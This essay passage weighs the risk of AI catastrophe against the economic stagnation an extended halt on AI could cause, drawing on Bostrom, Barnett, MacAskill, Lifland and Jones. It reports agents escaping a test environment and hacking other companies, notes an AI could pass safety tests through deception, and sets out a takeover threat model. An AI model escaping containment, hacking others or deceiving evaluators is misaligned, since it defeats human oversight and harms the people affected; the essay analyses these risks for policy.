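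Suppose a government gives half weight to anything that is not immediate. Lifting the halt would bring an immediate danger that it values at −6 and later benefits that it values at 10. If it lifts the halt today, the total is −6 + 5 = −1, so it refuses. If it lifts the halt next year, both count half and the total is −3 + 5 = 2, so it promises to do that. A year later, it faces the same calculation and postpones again.

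Bostrom points out that a halt could be extended repeatedly even if everyone were consistent. The very old and the very ill have the most to gain from faster medical progress, but they may never be the people in charge. Those in charge can wait a few decades for AI to become safer, and by the time their chosen date arrives, a new group has replaced them and prefers to wait a few decades more.

However, short-sighted leaders could just as easily end a halt too early if lifting it would bring investment before the next election and the danger would come later. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless postponement, and worries mainly about a single dominant actor or international body controlling the timing.

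### Who imposes the halt

The risk that a halt becomes permanent depends on which developers are still competing. Bostrom considers a pause by the leading developer fairly attractive because its length is limited. The developer gives up some of its lead to make its system safer, and the pause ends when a competitor catches up, unless that competitor also agrees to stop.

In July 2026, OpenAI paused model training after its agents escaped a test environment and hacked at least two other companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic later delayed training for six weeks, which its CEO, Dario Amodei, called "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Companies under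 that much competitive pressure will not voluntarily pause for long enough to cause a century of stagnation.

A national moratorium can last longer because a competitor's progress does not automatically end it. Bostrom thinks officials who impose one for practical reasons can lift it when those reasons no longer apply, but a mass movement might attach a stigma to superintelligence that outlives the original concern. A national halt might also exempt the armed forces, and AI development would then continue in secret with more emphasis on weapons. If one country halted AI and others didn't, technology would still advance elsewhere, and the country that halted could import the discoveries, much as a country with a shrinking population can.

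Bostrom thinks a halt is most likely to become permanent under a strictly enforced international ban, because development could not continue anywhere. Looser enforcement would leave AI development to the least cooperative states and to secret programmes. He suggests a more limited agreement instead. If the United States and China were equally advanced when dangerous systems came within reach, both could suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres were idle.

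### Whether a lasting halt would need global control

Barnett argues that a halt would need something like a global police state to last more than a few decades. Any country that broke the agreement could become enormously rich, and governments have failed to eliminate tax havens even though the rewards for running one are far smaller. Building AI would also keep getting cheaper. The price of computation has halved every two to three years since 1945, so even if a ban on chipmaking made computation eleven times as expensive, further progress could bring the price back down in about a decade.

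Better algorithms could lower the cost even faster. Barnett cites an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in computer vision halved about every nine months. If that rate held for AI in general, and the price of computing power halved every two and a half years, a training run that costs $10 billion today would cost about $60,000 in ten years. Governments would then have to monitor small laboratories and perhaps home computers, as well as researchers who share ideas online. Barnett fears that the resulting distrust and corruption could persist after the halt ended. He notes that four decades of communist rule still affect how people vote in eastern Germany.

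However, states would probably abandon the halt long before they accepted such control. Barnett acknowledges that his argument could show either that an indefinite halt is infeasible or that it would be terrible. His comparison with tax havens suggests that it is infeasible. Governments that will not give up control of their tax rates are unlikely to accept foreign inspectors in every laboratory, so a halt that required this would probably collapse within decades, before stagnation caused the most harm.

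One weakness of this reply is that governments may not face the choice all at once. Today they could enforce much of a halt by monitoring large data centres and the few factories that make the best chips, all of which rely on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. As the cost of building AI fell, they could tighten control a little every few years without taking a step large enough to provoke a revolt.

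The other weakness is that Barnett's figures depend on rapid progress in chips and algorithms, while the stagnation argument depends on progress fading without AI. If progress fades, building AI in secret stays expensive and the halt becomes easier to enforce. Both could be true at different times, with costs falling for a few decades and then levelling off. But the halt would first have to survive those decades, when it would be hardest to enforce.

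### How long other technologies stayed restricted

Barnett divides earlier moratoriums into those that ended quickly and those that became lasting bans. The next table includes several of his cases and adds genetically modified crops and supersonic flight.

| Technology and place | Start | Duration | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some gene-splicing experiments, worldwide | 1974 | Under two years | Safety rules that scientists agreed on |
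| Funding for research that could make viruses more dangerous, US | 2014 | Three years | A new review process |
| Approval of new modified crops, EU | 1998 | Almost six years | New labelling rules, amid a trade dispute |
| Growing modified crops, Switzerland | 2005 | At least 20 years | Nothing by 2025 |
| Nuclear power, Germany | 2011 | Planned for three months | Nothing; the last reactors closed in 2023 |
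| Civilian supersonic flight over land, US | 1973 | 52 years | A presidential order in 2025 to repeal the ban |
| Human cloning, many countries | 1990s | About three decades so far | Nothing |

Germany is Barnett's main example of a temporary halt that became permanent. After the Fukushima accident, the government shut its oldest reactors for three months and then decided to close them all. But a 2002 law already required Germany to phase out nuclear power, and the government had postponed the closures only a few months before the accident. The halt brought back an old policy that had strong support. Switzerland is a better example, because voters approved a five-year ban on growing genetically modified crops and parliament had extended it four times by 2021.

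Most of these restrictions required countries to give up very little. Germany could burn coal and gas and build wind turbines. European farmers grew few modified crops but fed their animals imported modified soya. Supersonic airliners saved wealthy passengers a few hours, and Concorde, the only one to stay in service for long, flew across the Atlantic until 2003 without creating enough demand for a successor. Hardly anyone has a strong reason to clone a person. A country that gave up AI might lose far more income and military power than any of these countries did.

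Restrictions also tended to give way when they became expensive. Belgium passed a law in 2003 to close its nuclear plants and repealed it in 2025, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made gas costly and unreliable. Japan shut down all its reactors after Fukushima and began restarting them in 2015. The United States, Canada and Argentina challenged Europe's freeze on modified crops because it hurt their exports. In each case, other countries' continued use of the technology showed what the restriction was costing, a comparison that a worldwide halt to AI would remove.

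Human cloning is the best evidence that a nearly worldwide restriction can last without a world government. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996 and monkeys by 2018, yet nobody has produced a confirmed human clone. Stigma and national laws have been enough to prevent it. The restriction on editing the genes of human embryos has held less well. In 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited, and a court sentenced him to three years in prison. A single violation of an AI halt could have a much larger effect than his did, because a country that secretly built superintelligence might change the world completely.

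Nuclear testing is closer to AI because it gives states a military advantage. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed in 1961 and the United States followed. In 1963 the three countries agreed to ban tests everywhere except underground. France kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. The three rivals agreed on a lasting restriction only after their first attempt had failed, and only because they could keep testing underground. A halt that allowed today's AI but nothing stronger would leave no similar way to continue the work.

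Without competition, a single authority can keep a useful technology out of a country for centuries. In the 1630s, Japan's rulers forbade their subjects to travel abroad and restricted the building of large ships. The limit on ships lasted until 1853, when the government lifted it because of an outside threat, a few months after American warships arrived. A world government would face no similar pressure from outsiders.

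These are only a few examples, and others could support a different conclusion. They suggest that governments often extend temporary restrictions, which favours Barnett's argument, but also that governments drop restrictions once these put them at a disadvantage to unrestricted rivals. A century-long halt to AI seems unlikely unless an authority with no serious rivals enforces it, or AI acquires a stigma like cloning's.

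### Rules for ending a halt

Governments could lower the risk of a permanent halt by deciding in advance how it ends and, most importantly, what happens if they later fail to agree. A halt with an expiry date ends unless they agree to extend it, but one that lasts until somebody certifies that a condition has been met continues for as long as they disagree.

In 1994, the US Congress banned many semi-automatic weapons for ten years, and the ban ended in 2004 because Congress did not renew it. The International Whaling Commission voted in 1982 to halt commercial whaling with no end date, but promised to reconsider by 1990. Its scientists later devised a method for setting safe catch limits. But lifting the halt takes a three-quarters majority, which supporters of whaling have never had, so it remains in force more than 35 years after the review date.

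A halt with an expiry date can still be extended, as happened in Switzerland, but each extension gives opponents a chance to end it. Suppose each term lasts five years and every extension has the same independent chance of passing.

| Chance that each extension passes | Halt lasts 50 years | 100 years | 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 13% | 1.4% | 0.02% |
| 95% | 63% | 38% | 14% |

An expiry date offers much less protection against a permanent halt if extensions become routine, as they might once people get used to life without advanced AI. Governments could require a larger majority for each further extension, but a government determined to keep the halt could try to repeal that rule.

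An expiry date could lift the halt while AI is still unsafe, so some proposals use a safety condition instead. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws ask the leading companies to work together to slow development until they make progress on safety. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes a more precise condition, based on tests for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer and other developers would stop related work until they have adequate safeguards. The paper cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought companies should pause if they found sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

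It is hard to choose a safety standard that developers can meet and that still protects people. Bostrom thinks a rule that allows advanced AI once it meets safety standards might in theory be better than an outright ban, but that officials would struggle to define the standards precisely enough. The halt may never end if officials demand proof that nothing can go wrong, but if they require only "progress", companies could end it whenever they want.

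A standard based on probability could avoid both extremes. In one of Bostrom's models, a system's chance of failing each safety test equals its risk of causing catastrophe. If officials required five passes in a row and the results were independent, a system with a 1% risk would qualify 95% of the time, one with a 20% risk 33% of the time, and one with a 50% risk 3% of the time. This rule would screen out most of the worst systems without requiring certainty. But a third of systems with a 20% risk would still qualify, which is far too many when failure could kill everyone. The results also might not be independent, since an AI that can pass one test through deception may be able to pass all five that way.

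Governments could set an expiry date for a halt and allow an extension only if independent evaluators find that specific dangers remain. Supporters of the halt would have to keep showing that it was necessary, and developers would not have to prove that AI is completely safe, which is impossible. This rule would make a halt of several centuries much less likely. But people who think superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone have good reason to reject the rule, because for them one mistaken expiry would be worse than any number of unnecessary extensions.

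## How to weigh stagnation against AI catastrophe

To judge how many needless extensions of a halt would outweigh the benefit of avoiding one disaster, we need to know how likely stagnation and AI catastrophe are, and whose lives count. People who have thought carefully about both questions disagree enormously.

### Why the probabilities differ so much

In an endnote to *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill estimated a 35% chance that the world stagnates this century and a 3% chance that misaligned AI takes over. Lifland estimated 5% for stagnation and 35% for takeover. Stagnation here means that economic growth slows without a global catastrophe, so neither stagnation estimate is the probability that humanity permanently loses its potential.

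Much of the gap between MacAskill's and Lifland's stagnation forecasts comes from when they expect AI powerful enough to transform the economy. MacAskill's figures imply about a 33% chance of such AI by 2100, while Lifland gives 80%. Stagnation is unlikely in a century that has transformative AI, so Lifland could not put its probability much above 20%, whatever he thought about research or birth rates. Dividing each stagnation forecast by the forecaster's probability of no transformative AI by 2100 separates the effect of AI timelines from their other disagreements.

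| | MacAskill | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI by 2100 | 33% | 80% |
| AI takeover if it arrives | 9% | 44% |
| Stagnation if it does not | 52% | 25% |
| AI takeover, overall | 3% | 35% |
| Stagnation, overall | 35% | 5% |

If Lifland adopted MacAskill's timelines and kept his other views, he would put stagnation at about 17% and AI takeover at about 14%. Their stagnation estimates would then differ by only a factor of two, but Lifland's takeover estimate would still be nearly five times MacAskill's. Timelines therefore explain most of their disagreement about stagnation and a smaller part of their disagreement about takeover.

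The third row matters more than the last for a decision about a halt. A halt that lasted all century would rule out transformative AI, so MacAskill's estimate of the chance of stagnation would rise to about 52% and Lifland's to 25%. These figures are probably a bit too high for a halt that began now, because people would still have today's AI.

The rest of the disagreement about stagnation concerns other technologies and research productivity. MacAskill estimates that research effort has grown at least 500-fold since 1800 while productivity growth has stayed level or fallen slightly. Lifland accepts the estimate of research effort but thinks it plausible that true productivity growth has risen between 5-fold and 50-fold and that the statistics miss most of the increase. It is hard to believe that the statistics are wrong by that much.

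Lifland's figure for takeover is the product of six probabilities, each of which assumes the steps before it:

- By 2100, developers can afford to build AI that plans strategically and outperforms people at gaining power (80%).
- They have strong incentives to build and use it (85%).
- Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that merely look attractive to use (75%).
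- Some systems do seek power and cause more than a trillion dollars of damage (90%).
- Humanity permanently loses control (80%).
- The loss of control is an existential catastrophe (95%).

Small changes in the probabilities change the product a lot. Lowering each one by ten points would reduce it from 35% to 16%. Carlsmith, who devised the framework, first arrived at 5% and later raised his estimate above 10%. Two reviewers of his report gave much higher chances of an AI catastrophe by 2070: Soares said more than 77%, and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo said 65%. Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with strong track records, estimated a 25% chance of takeover by 2100. Five of its members estimated a 5% chance of stagnation, with individual answers from 1% to 10%. Lifland is one of the five, so their forecast is not independent support for his. He says that after more thought, his estimate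 for takeover could end up anywhere between 10% and 90%.

MacAskill praised the review in a comment but said he was too busy to engage with its arguments. His views have since moved much closer to Lifland's. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said he takes seriously the possibility that human-level AI could arrive within three to five years, and that he now works on preparing for it. The book had left open whether speeding up AI would be good or bad, partly because faster AI progress might prevent stagnation. In the interview, he recommends slowing down the "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself and other technology. He thinks economic growth of about 10% a year would be a good pace, which is well above stagnation but much slower than the explosion he fears.

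If MacAskill adopted Lifland's timelines and kept his other views from 2022, his estimate of the chance of stagnation would drop from 35% to about 10%, and his estimate of the chance of takeover would rise from 3% to about 7%. Lifland is at least as worried about AI as before, and co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 in which AI overtakes human researchers within a few years. The mathematical results of 2026 also fit short timelines much better than a one-in-three chance of transformative AI by 2100. But they provide much less evidence about the second row of the table, where most of the disagreement about takeover lies.

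### If everyone who might ever live counts

On the impersonal view, people who might live in the future count as much as people alive today, which can make any delay seem terrible. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom 2003) estimates that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, could support 10²³ biological humans at a time. Each second of delay in settling it would therefore lose more than ten trillion potential lives.

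Yet Bostrom concludes that safety matters far more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so any realistic delay uses up a tiny share of the time available. Suppose the future lasts a billion years and each year is equally valuable. A delay of ten million years then loses 1% of the total, and so does one extra percentage point of extinction risk. If the future lasts longer, a percentage point is worth an even longer delay, which is why Bostrom claims that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years.

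By the same arithmetic, a plateau of 200 years followed by a full recovery loses one five-millionth of the future. Avoiding that loss would not justify even a ten-thousandth of a percentage point of extra extinction risk. The dangers people face during the plateau matter far more than the lost time. At 1% a century, they add up to about 2% over 200 years, about 100,000 times the loss from the delay itself.

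Bostrom's argument depends on an extremely low discount rate. If people valued each year 0.1% less than the one before, a delay of 200 years would reduce the future's value by 18%. Many philosophers think it wrong to discount well-being merely because it comes later, but anyone who discounts it at an ordinary rate will reject Bostrom's conclusion.

A halt can therefore be a mistake on the impersonal view only if it adds to existential risk. Suppose humanity has a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI without a halt and a 5% chance with one. Let x be the chance that the halt itself leads to some other existential catastrophe, such as permanent stagnation or a war that advanced AI would have prevented. Humanity's chance of a good future is 90% without the halt and 0.95 × (1 − x) with it. The two are equal when

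x = 1 − 0.90/0.95 ≈ 5.3%

This catastrophe matters only in the 95% of cases where AI does not cause one, so it adds exactly five percentage points to the total risk. Halting AI is the worse option only if it adds more than that.

This example assumes that a halt is meant to last 50 years and that AI would otherwise have removed every other danger from the start. If those dangers carry a 1% risk of catastrophe per century, the wait adds half a percentage point of risk. A 2% chance that the halt becomes permanent adds two more, for a total of about 2.5 points, and the halt is worthwhile. If the dangers instead carry a 0.1% risk per year, or roughly 10% per century, the wait alone adds nearly five points. The total is then about seven, and the halt does more harm than good.

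A century-long halt is harder to judge. MacAskill's figures give a 52% chance that the world would then stagnate. Using his example of how long stagnation might last, the chance that it ends in catastrophe is 8% to 26%, depending on the background danger. The halt would add 4 to 14 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, or 1 to 9 points with Lifland's figures. Both ranges include the five-point threshold, but they are probably too high because they assume that nobody could resume AI development to escape the stagnation.

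The benefit of a halt is just as uncertain. If transformative AI has a 9% chance of taking over, as MacAskill's figures imply, halving that risk reduces it by 4.5 percentage points, which barely offsets the low end of the expected loss from stagnation on his figures. If the chance is 44%, halving it reduces it by 22 points, far more than the highest estimate of that loss on either set of figures. So whether a halt is worthwhile depends more on the estimate of AI risk than on the estimate of stagnation.

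In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett objects that *Astronomical Waste* does not apply to AI, because AI systems that destroyed humanity could still settle the galaxy. If their civilization had a 50% chance of being as valuable as a human one, a halt that cut the risk of takeover from 10% to 5% would raise the chance of a valuable future by only 2.5 percentage points. If, as Lifland thinks, their civilization would be bad at least 95% of the time, the gain would be close to five points.

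### If only people alive today count

The person-affecting view counts only the interests of people who already exist. They will all die eventually without much better medicine, so delay is far more harmful by this standard. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

People alive today can expect to live another 40 years on average. Bostrom assumes that superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. About 0.07% of people that age die each year, and at that rate a person would live another 1,400 years on average. If launching superintelligence carries a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy whenever

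(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%. The threshold depends heavily on how much longer people would live. If superintelligence added only 20 years, it would be 33%, or 67% if life also became twice as good.

The 97% figure compares launching now with never launching at all. Bostrom then allows people to wait while safety research lowers the risk. Let p₀ be the risk of launching today, r the rate at which that risk falls, m₀ the yearly death rate before superintelligence and m₁ the death rate after a successful launch. The wait that gives people the longest life expectancy is

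t = (1/r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

If the result is negative, the best choice is to launch at once.

Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. Then r is −ln(0.9), or 0.105. With m₀ = 1/40 and m₁ = 1/1,400, the fraction in the formula is about 5.4. Multiplying it by 0.5 gives 2.7. The natural logarithm of 2.7 is 0.99, and dividing that by r gives about 9.4 years.

By then the risk has fallen to 19%. Another year of research would lower it by nearly two percentage points, but in that year about 2.5% of people would die and miss their chance at a far longer life. These effects cancel out, so people gain nothing by waiting longer. In this model, the best policy for existing people therefore carries a 19% chance of killing them all.

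However, the model exaggerates the harm of waiting. Its constant death rate of 2.5% would mean about 200 million deaths a year, while the 170,000 a day that Bostrom cites comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.76% of the population. With that lower rate, the formula gives a wait of about 20 years instead of nine. The right answer is between the two, probably 15 to 20 years, because the death rate of people alive today will rise as they age.

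Barnett thinks delaying AI by a year would clearly be worth it if it cut extinction risk by ten percentage points, but delaying it by ten years to cut the risk by one point would not. Both judgments are consistent with a death rate of 170,000 a day. One point of extinction risk amounts to about 80 million expected deaths. Even if AI could prevent every death from its first day, a one-year delay would lead to fewer deaths than that, and a ten-year delay would lead to about seven and a half times that number. Barnett estimates that a ten-year delay would lead to nearly a billion deaths, but at 170,000 a day the total is closer to 620 million.

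The formula also gives the best waiting time if the aim is humanity's survival instead of existing people's life expectancy. A model that Bostrom cites balances the yearly danger from other causes against the yearly fall in AI risk. If superintelligence would remove a yearly danger h, and AI risk falls at a yearly rate r, the best time to launch is when AI risk has fallen to h/(h + r). The next table compares the two aims for an AI risk that starts at 50%, using Bostrom's original death rates.

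| Yearly fall in AI risk | Best wait for existing people | Best wait for survival, other dangers 0.1% a year | Best wait for survival, other dangers 1% a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | None | 117 years | 228 years |
| 10% | 9 years | 38 years | 59 years |
| 50% | 4 years | 8 years | 12 years |

If safety research is slow, someone who cares only about existing people should launch AI at once, even at a 50% risk of catastrophe, because the risk falls too slowly for those people to benefit before they die. Someone who cares about humanity's survival should instead wait a century or two, which is long enough for stagnation to set in. If safety research is fast, both should wait a few years.

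Nobody knows how fast the risk would fall, and it is unlikely to fall at a constant rate for a century. Bostrom expects moderate safety progress until developers have a system capable of superintelligence, very fast progress in the first months of studying it, and diminishing returns after that. In his more detailed models, the best policy is therefore often to develop AI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before using it widely. A halt imposed now would come before the period when he expects safety progress to be fastest.

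Several other changes to the model lengthen the wait. People may care less about years in the distant future, or may not value a thousand extra years a hundred times as much as ten. Better medicine would have a larger effect. Bostrom writes that if people became confident that ageing would kill 90% fewer of them within five years, it might make sense to launch in 50 years, because fewer people would die during that wait than during a ten-year wait now. A government that halted general AI but supported research on ageing could therefore remove much of the case against the halt.

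The best date also differs from person to person. An 85-year-old may not live to the end of a ten-year pause, while a healthy teenager loses little by waiting. Bostrom notes that giving extra weight to the old, the sick and the poor makes the best date earlier.

### How much danger higher incomes are worth

Bostrom's results come almost entirely from longer lives. The stagnation argument is mostly about income, and income turns out to justify much less risk.

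Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, considers an AI that raises growth to 10% a year but has a 1% chance of killing everyone in each year that people use it. Using the AI for another year raises consumption by 10% in exchange for a 1% chance of death, so it is worthwhile as long as a year of life is worth less than ten years' consumption. Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. As people get richer, they value life more relative to consumption, and at some point they should switch the AI off.

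When they reach that point depends on γ, which measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls. If γ is 1, the value of life rises so slowly that people should keep the AI running for 40 years. By then they are 55 times as rich and have accepted a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have accepted a 4% risk. If the AI is twice as dangerous, they should never switch it on for any γ from 1 to 2.

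Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a single risk at the start. He compares taking that risk with a world without AI in which growth stays at 2% a year. The table shows the highest risk of extinction worth accepting. The last column assumes instead that growth without AI starts at 2% and fades as it would with β = 3 and a constant number of researchers.

| γ | AI raises growth to 10% | AI makes income infinite at once | AI raises growth to 10% and halves the death rate | AI raises growth to 10%, and growth would otherwise fade |
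|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 40% |
| 2 | 5% | 7% | 29% | 7% |
| 3 | 2% | 3% | 27% | 3% |

When γ is 2 or more, money can buy only so much well-being, and Americans are already close to the limit, so even infinite income is worth only a small risk. A lower death rate is worth much more because it offsets the risk of extinction directly, for example by giving someone who accepts a chance of dying in a disaster a lower chance of dying of cancer.

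The last column shows that the prospect of stagnation raises the acceptable risk by only about two percentage points if γ is 2 and by one point if γ is 3. If growth without AI stopped completely today, the acceptable risk would rise much more, to 12% and 7%, but nobody expects human research to stop overnight.

Part of the reason is that Jones discounts the future by about 2% a year overall, so a year of well-being two centuries from now counts for less than a fiftieth of one today. With less discounting, AI that only raises income becomes harder to justify, because extinction would destroy a future that counts for more. But if AI also halved the death rate, Jones finds that even a 90% risk could be acceptable. With a constant number of births, longer lives mean a larger population, and this counts as an enormous gain in a model that adds up everyone's well-being. I find that result hard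 to take seriously as advice, since people could also enlarge the population without risking extinction, by having more children.

Jones's model leaves out the possibility of making AI safer by waiting. Houlden's post *‘The AI Dilemma’* (2024) extends the model to include it. In August 2025, Houlden reported a programming error in the original results on pauses and published new code, which shows that pausing is the best choice in some of the cases.

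### Objections to counting only existing people

Häggström was appalled by Bostrom's paper. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects that it counts only people alive today, although Bostrom's own earlier work did much to make future generations central to the debate. Bostrom says he adopted the person-affecting view only to see where it leads. Häggström suspects that this disclaimer will let Bostrom promote a reckless policy and disown it when challenged. He adds that researchers are responsible for which analysis they publish first. In a preface to the online version, Bostrom says he set the impersonal analysis aside to keep the text from growing longer, and that he might never do it.

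A second objection is that the model leaves out much of what matters to existing people, whom it is meant to serve. Häggström doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. A commenter on Bostrom's post adds that people want their children to be happy, the world not to end, and their world to be one they understand, none of which is included in a calculation of life expectancy.

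The strongest version of this point holds even for people who care little about the distant future. Suppose a machine would kill 97% of people, chosen at random, and let the other 3% live for 1,400 years. For each person alive today, this is the same gamble as a 97% chance that everybody dies and a 3% chance that everybody lives that long. Hardly anyone would agree to use the machine, and the original gamble seems even worse, because it would probably leave nobody to carry on. Jones acknowledges that his model has the same gap, since it treats the certain death of 10% of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance of extinction. He says that treating them differently could lead to more cautious thresholds.

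Häggström also raises consent, since a patient decides whether to have surgery, but a company that launched superintelligence would decide for eight billion people. He thinks requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, so he asks instead for the support of a solid majority of the world's population. This demand seems reasonable, but it applies to a halt as well, because a halt also imposes a risk of death on people who have not agreed to it, especially those who are old or ill.

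In reply to his critics, Bostrom says he does not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but thinks it should get some weight in a "moral parliament", in which several moral theories share influence over a decision. He also argues that governments act more as if they served their current citizens than everyone who might ever live. For example, they spend far more on present consumption than on preventing climate change, and pass large debts on to their successors.

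That describes governments fairly, but it doesn't show that they are indifferent to extinction. One critic in the discussion points out that governments store nuclear waste with people centuries from now in mind. Most people seem to hold a view between the two extremes. They care most about themselves and their families, a good deal about the next few generations, and a little about whether humanity has any future.

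### A dilemma for the stagnation argument

Both moral views create a problem for anyone who opposes halting AI because it could cause stagnation. On the impersonal view, the prosperity that people miss during a long plateau hardly matters if growth eventually resumes. On the person-affecting view, that prosperity matters a great deal, but most of it would go to people who do not exist yet.

If research effort stopped rising today and β is 3, living standards in 40 years would be about 1.6 times today's, instead of 2.2 times with steady growth. That is a serious loss for people alive now, but the plateau that a shrinking population could cause would come centuries after they die. Their greatest loss from halting AI would be the chance of much longer lives, but that is a separate argument from stagnation.

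Someone might object that a halt would lead to the deaths of existing people and also prevent humanity from settling other star systems. These arguments rest on different moral views, so it would be a mistake to add them together. On the impersonal view, the deaths matter little compared with a small change in extinction risk, while on the person-affecting view, the lost settlement matters only if people alive today would have shared in it.

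Permanent stagnation avoids the problem because the impersonal view treats it as almost as bad as extinction. The break-even calculation gives it full weight. But anyone who relies on this point must show that a halt has a substantial chance of causing a permanent loss, not just that growth would slow for a few centuries.

Another reply is to care about the next few generations without caring equally about the next billion years. This view is closer to what most people believe, and the stagnation argument is strongest under it. Suppose everyone who lives in the next 200 years counts equally and nobody after that counts. Using Jones's value of life, two centuries of fading growth instead of steady 2% growth would reduce total well-being by about 16% if γ is 1 and by about 4% if γ is 2. A government with these values should regard two centuries of stagnation as about as bad as a 4% to 16% chance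 that everyone dies now.

That is a large harm, but a halt causes it only if it lasts for most of the two centuries, and most halts probably would not. If a halt had a 10% chance of lasting that long, the expected harm would equal that of a 0.4% to 1.6% risk of extinction. Considering only this harm, a halt that cut the danger from AI from 10% to 5% would still be well worth it. If it cut the danger by only one percentage point, the expected harm could be larger or smaller than the benefit.

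The comparison leaves out the possibility that AI could have raised growth far above 2%. That would make the loss much larger if γ is 1, but if γ is 2, even infinite income would raise the loss only from 4% to about 7%. The comparison also leaves out the possibility that AI could have let several generations live much longer, which Jones's results suggest would matter more than all the lost income. Someone with moderate concern for the future therefore has good reason to oppose a very long halt, mostly because of the medical advances that would be lost.

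A person who is unsure which moral view is right could give each some influence, as Bostrom suggests. The two views lead to more similar policies than you would expect from their thresholds, at least if safety research makes steady progress. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait is 9 to 20 years for existing people, depending on the death rate, and 38 to 59 years for humanity's survival. Under both views, a temporary delay is better than launching today or halting forever. If the risk falls by only 2% a year, this compromise is not available.

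### Whether poor evidence makes the two risks equal

Every number in these comparisons is uncertain, but that does not make the two probabilities equal or mean that the dangers cancel out. Permanent stagnation requires a halt that lasts, human research that fades, no alternative that works and no recovery before disaster strikes. An AI catastrophe also requires several steps, but Lifland considers each of the six he lists likely, while few people think a halt is likely to last for centuries.

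Barnett argues that nobody can predict a policy's effects over millions or billions of years, since experts disagree even about what a housing policy will do in the next twenty or thirty. He concludes that decisions about AI should rest mainly on its effects on people alive today. The difficulty of prediction is a good reason to distrust precise claims about the far future, including Bostrom's. But it weakens the stagnation argument at least as much, because that argument depends on birth rates and research productivity over several centuries. The prediction that superintelligence might kill everyone soon after its launch may be wrong, but it does not require forecasting that far ahead.

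People can also learn while they wait. Suppose the risk of launching superintelligence now is either 1% or 19%, and experts think the two are equally likely, so the average risk is 10%. If ten years of research showed which figure was correct, people could launch in the safer case and keep working in the other until the risk had fallen to, say, 5%. The average risk would then be 3%. If the research had only a 50% chance of showing which figure was correct, and people launched anyway when it didn't, the average would be 6.5%. Other dangers would add between 0.1 and 1 percentage point of risk over the first ten years of waiting.

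Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion in a model where developers repeatedly test a system whose true risk they do not know. Their best plan is to launch early if the system keeps passing and late if it keeps failing. The tests help only modestly, because he assumes they are infrequent and cannot reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. They also help only if those in charge are willing to act on the results.

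Barnett doubts that a pause would teach people much. He argues that aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because people used them widely, saw what went wrong and fixed it, and that laboratory research alone achieved much less. He thinks AI is improving in the same way. The historical pattern is real, but while people could learn from plane crashes, nobody would be left to learn from an AI failure that killed everyone. During a halt, people could still study the systems already in use, though these might behave differently from much more powerful ones.

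People would also learn about stagnation by waiting, and they would lose less in doing so. If β is 3 and research effort stayed constant, growth would fall from 2% to about 1.4% after ten years and 1.1% after twenty. Growth figures are noisy, but a fall that large would be hard to miss over two decades. After ten years, people would be only about 3% poorer than with steady growth. They could then resume AI development if human research was slowing faster than they had expected, provided the halt still allowed it.

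Waiting does less lasting harm to income than to lives, because a society can catch up on lost growth, but the 62 million people who die each year cannot come back if AI later proves safe. Waiting for evidence is therefore worthwhile only while researchers are learning something that could change the decision. In about three years, MacAskill went from being unsure whether to speed up AI to recommending a slower intelligence explosion, largely because of new evidence about how fast AI was improving. Estimates that can change that much so quickly are a poor basis for an irreversible decision, whether to launch superintelligence or to ban it forever.
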